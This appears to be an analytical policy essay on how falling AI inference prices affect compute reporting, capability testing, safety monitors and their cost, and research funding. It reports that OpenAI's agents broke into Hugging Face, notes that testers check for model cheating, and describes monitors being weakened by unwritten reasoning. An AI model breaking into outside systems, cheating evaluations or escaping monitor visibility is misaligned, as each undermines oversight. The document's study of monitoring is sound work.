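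Governments also need to know how much computing power each of the largest developers uses. OpenAI is the only one that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ran from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Counting the chips that each company owns would miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent it. Monitoring only the largest data centers could miss inference, which a developer can spread over many sites. Cloud companies could report their largest customers' usage each quarter, split between serving users and research if the developers supplied the breakdown.

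While the best models are still expensive to run, a public body could buy enough inference to see what they can do at full effort, and fund defensive work that defenders couldn't afford themselves. At Astra's public price, $15 million would cover a project about the size of OpenAI's whole mathematics effort. Governments would have to negotiate access to unreleased models or require it by law, because money alone won't secure it.

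Lawmakers should write rules that will still work when frontier capabilities become cheap. Leicht warns that opponents of regulation could use a period of high prices to win broad exemptions for open-weight models, and that legislatures might not close them in time. The same caution applies to emergency powers over data centers. A law could make those powers expire after two years unless the legislature renewed them. By then, many more people would probably be able to run the capability that had justified the powers.

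## What changing costs do to safety testing and monitoring

Safety researchers use the same chips and tokens as everyone else, so cheaper computation helps them study anything that models could already do a year ago. It helps much less with finding out what the newest model can do, because that model has to be run at full effort. In the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, but that the same capabilities would become cheap soon afterwards. Testers who avoided the expense might therefore fail to foresee what many people would soon be able to do.

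### What it costs to test an agent

Testing a model as an agent costs more than asking it exam questions because each task may take millions of tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) ran 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. A large developer could easily afford that, but many university groups couldn't. Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight.

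Testers used to save money by shortening the test. On exam-style benchmarks, using a hundredth of the computation can leave the ranking of models almost unchanged, but Hugging Face reports savings of only 2- to 3.5-fold on agent benchmarks. Spending more doesn't guarantee a good measurement, because the software around the model affects both cost and score. On a test of how well agents use websites, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

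Tests of hacking ability need long runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each of 71 tasks, which would cost about $3,600 per model at that average price.

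Longer tasks cost far more. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. The agent used millions of tokens on tasks that would take the person an hour, and billions on week-long tasks. If a $10 attempt used its full 50 million tokens, a million tokens cost 20 cents. At that rate, a billion-token attempt costs $200, and five attempts at each of 100 such tasks cost $100,000. Testing ten new models a year would then cost $1 million in tokens alone, so Cottier's estimate looks reasonable.

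Cheaper tokens wouldn't remove the other delays in testing. A time-horizon estimate is based on roughly 1,000 runs, which METR could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because tasks and software break and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some releases because it lacks the capacity to test them.

### Why a score depends on the budget

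On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the first result could put the model in the wrong risk category.

The token budget also changes a model's time horizon. AISI estimated the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks at about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. At 20 cents per million tokens, those limits cost 50 cents and $10. A cheap test can therefore understate what a model would do for an ordinary criminal, let alone a government. It can also understate the speed of progress, because newer models make better use of large budgets. Over the past year, the trend in these horizons was about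 60% steeper at the higher limit.

McFadyen and colleagues used a simple calculation to check whether a model was still improving when its tokens ran out:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 37% with 25 million tokens and 40% with 50 million, its score is still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 40% is a minimum estimate of what it can do. A gain of less than one point was treated as a sign that the score had levelled off. A flat curve is weaker evidence of a real limit than it looks, because better tools or more separate attempts might still raise the score.

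A test result also goes out of date as prices fall. An attack cost of $60 per target may reassure officials, but if prices fall tenfold in a year, the same attack would then cost $6. The drop could take less than a year. On competition mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing 10 cents roughly matched what $1 models had achieved three months earlier. A useful test report would therefore give success rates at several budgets and a date for repeating the test with newer, cheaper models.

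Testers can cut some of the expense by stopping when further runs would add little information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that tracks the uncertainty in a score and ends sampling when the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. In trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and WritingBench, so the savings may be smaller on long agent tasks, where testers can afford only a few runs.

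Stopping a test early is riskiest when success is rare. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, 20 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. An attacker who can pay for 1,000 attempts at $10 each should still expect about five successes. AISI's software requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, which protects against stopping too soon but reduces the savings on the tests where a mistake would be most serious.

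### What a monitor adds to the bill

Once a model is in use, a developer can have a second model monitor its inputs, reasoning or actions and alert someone to anything suspicious. The cost depends on how much the monitor reads and on its price relative to the model it watches. In this invented example, an agent uses a million tokens at $10 per million, and the monitor costs $1 per million.

| How the monitoring works | Cost of monitoring | Share of the agent's $10 |
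|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads everything once | $1.00 | 10% |
| It also writes 200,000 tokens of its own reasoning | $1.20 | 12% |
| It checks ten times during the job and rereads the whole history each time | $5.50 | 55% |
| A screening model at 10 cents per million reads everything, and the monitor reads the 5% it flags | $0.15 | 1.5% |

The share changes when one price changes more than the other. If competition cuts the agent's price to $2 while the monitor still costs $1, having the monitor read everything once adds 50% to the agent's cost. If the best agent costs $50 and a good enough monitor costs 10 cents, it adds 0.2%. As the cost of a given level of performance falls, monitoring therefore becomes cheaper relative to a frontier agent, provided that a monitor of the same ability remains good enough. If the agent's work becomes harder to follow, the developer will need a better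 monitor, and the saving may disappear.

Most published overheads are higher than the 10% in the simplest case. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first system for blocking dangerous requests and answers raised computing costs by 23.7%. A separate Anthropic study found that using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku model to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25%. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches the company spent up to 16% of total compute on models that reason about its safety rules, which is equivalent to adding 19% to the rest of the compute.

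OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. It checks the models' reasoning and internal state and sends suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The run stops if staff can't clear a case within 30 minutes.

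Developers are also designing cheaper safeguards. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning model should read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes a similar system that runs a cheap check on every exchange and a more expensive one only on suspicious exchanges. It reports much lower computing costs, fewer false alarms and better protection than the first version. Another Anthropic method reuses calculations the main model has already done, with little loss of accuracy in tests. Falling overhead can therefore result from better engineering, so a regulator should look at what a safeguard catches as well as what it costs.

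### Whether price competition weakens safeguards

Competition makes the same overhead harder to afford. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to produce. Monitoring that adds 20% to the running cost would take 80 cents from the $6 profit. If rivals force the price down to $5, the same 80 cents would come out of a $1 profit. Independent hosts of open-weight models already sell close to cost, so they would have even less profit to cover it.

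Cost has affected safeguards before. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that overhead and false refusals made the first version less practical to deploy. OpenAI has still expanded monitoring during the 2026 price war. It told reporters that it wouldn't charge customers for the internal system. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also began monitoring all customer use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Astra was an expensive model, so this is weak evidence about monitoring on the cheapest ones. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom, commenting on OpenAI's wider slowdown, said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

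Delays can hurt a company's business more than spending on computation does. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A company under pressure could keep its monitors running but shorten the tests before a release.

A more efficient model can be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a method called recurrent depth, which reduces the computation needed for each prompt but leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. Reading the written reasoning would reveal less of what the model is doing, even if the developer spends as much on monitoring. Monitoring the model's internal state may partly make up for this, but outside researchers usually can't do that with a closed model.

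Requiring every developer to monitor its riskiest uses would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by doing less. The rule would need to specify performance in independent tests, because a fixed spending requirement would penalise a company that found a cheaper method. Developers and hosts that the rule didn't cover could still undercut those that complied.

### What outside researchers can afford

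Falling prices help researchers who need a model with a certain level of ability, such as one that can write software while they test a new monitor. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a $320,000 set of experiments would cost $32,000–64,000 a year later. Open-weight models also let researchers inspect the parameters and repeat an experiment without the developer's permission.

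Someone investigating why a particular model misbehaved can't substitute a cheaper one. Individual models' list prices have fallen only about 7% a year, so repeating the $320,000 study on the same model a year later would still cost nearly $300,000. For new models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen. They warned that this burdens small academic groups, especially in studies that compare many models.

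The simplest remedy is for developers to give researchers free or discounted use of their models. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens. This gives outsiders quick access to closed models, sometimes before release. But a developer can turn away critics, withdraw access or limit what researchers publish, and researchers who depend on its help have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed period and protects the right to publish would reduce the problem, though the developer would still choose whom to invite.

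Public computing gives researchers more independence. At $4 per chip-hour, renting a rack of 72 advanced chips for a year costs about $2.5 million, which is a small sum for a government. Many groups could share the rack to study open-weight models, including how they behave with large token budgets. But chips alone don't give researchers access to closed models. A public cluster also becomes outdated quickly, and its managers have to choose between projects.

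Grants let researchers spend money on either tokens or chips, but current grants are small for frontier work. In February 2026, AISI announced 60 projects under an alignment research programme with £27 million in total funding, an average of at most £450,000 each. A single $320,000 evaluation would use up much of an average grant.

Sharing results would make any of these budgets go further. Hugging Face argues that developers, academics and auditors often pay for overlapping tests and publish only a final score. If they released the full record of each run in a common format, others could study failures without paying for the runs again. Some records from tests of hacking or biology would be dangerous to publish, and published tasks could end up in the training data of later models. Sharing this material only among approved testers would avoid much of the risk but exclude many of the researchers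 who can't afford their own tests.

If a rule set safety budgets as a share of development spending, they would grow with the cost of frontier models. Even 0.1% of Anthropic's recent computing bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter would raise almost $40 million a year, enough for more than 100 evaluations at $320,000 each. But the rule would have to define what counts as safety spending. OpenAI's 16% covered safety checks on products, including image and video generation, so a company could meet a generous target without testing for any new dangerous capabilities. The rule would also raise little from a small developer that had trained a dangerous model cheaply.

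Paying the money into an independent fund would stop companies from relabelling existing work and from choosing who evaluates them. Governments would probably need a law to collect the levy and a separate right of access to the newest models, since a developer could otherwise pay and refuse the tests. The fund would also have to pay for people to design tasks and read the results, because METR's experience suggests that more tokens alone wouldn't produce many more evaluations.
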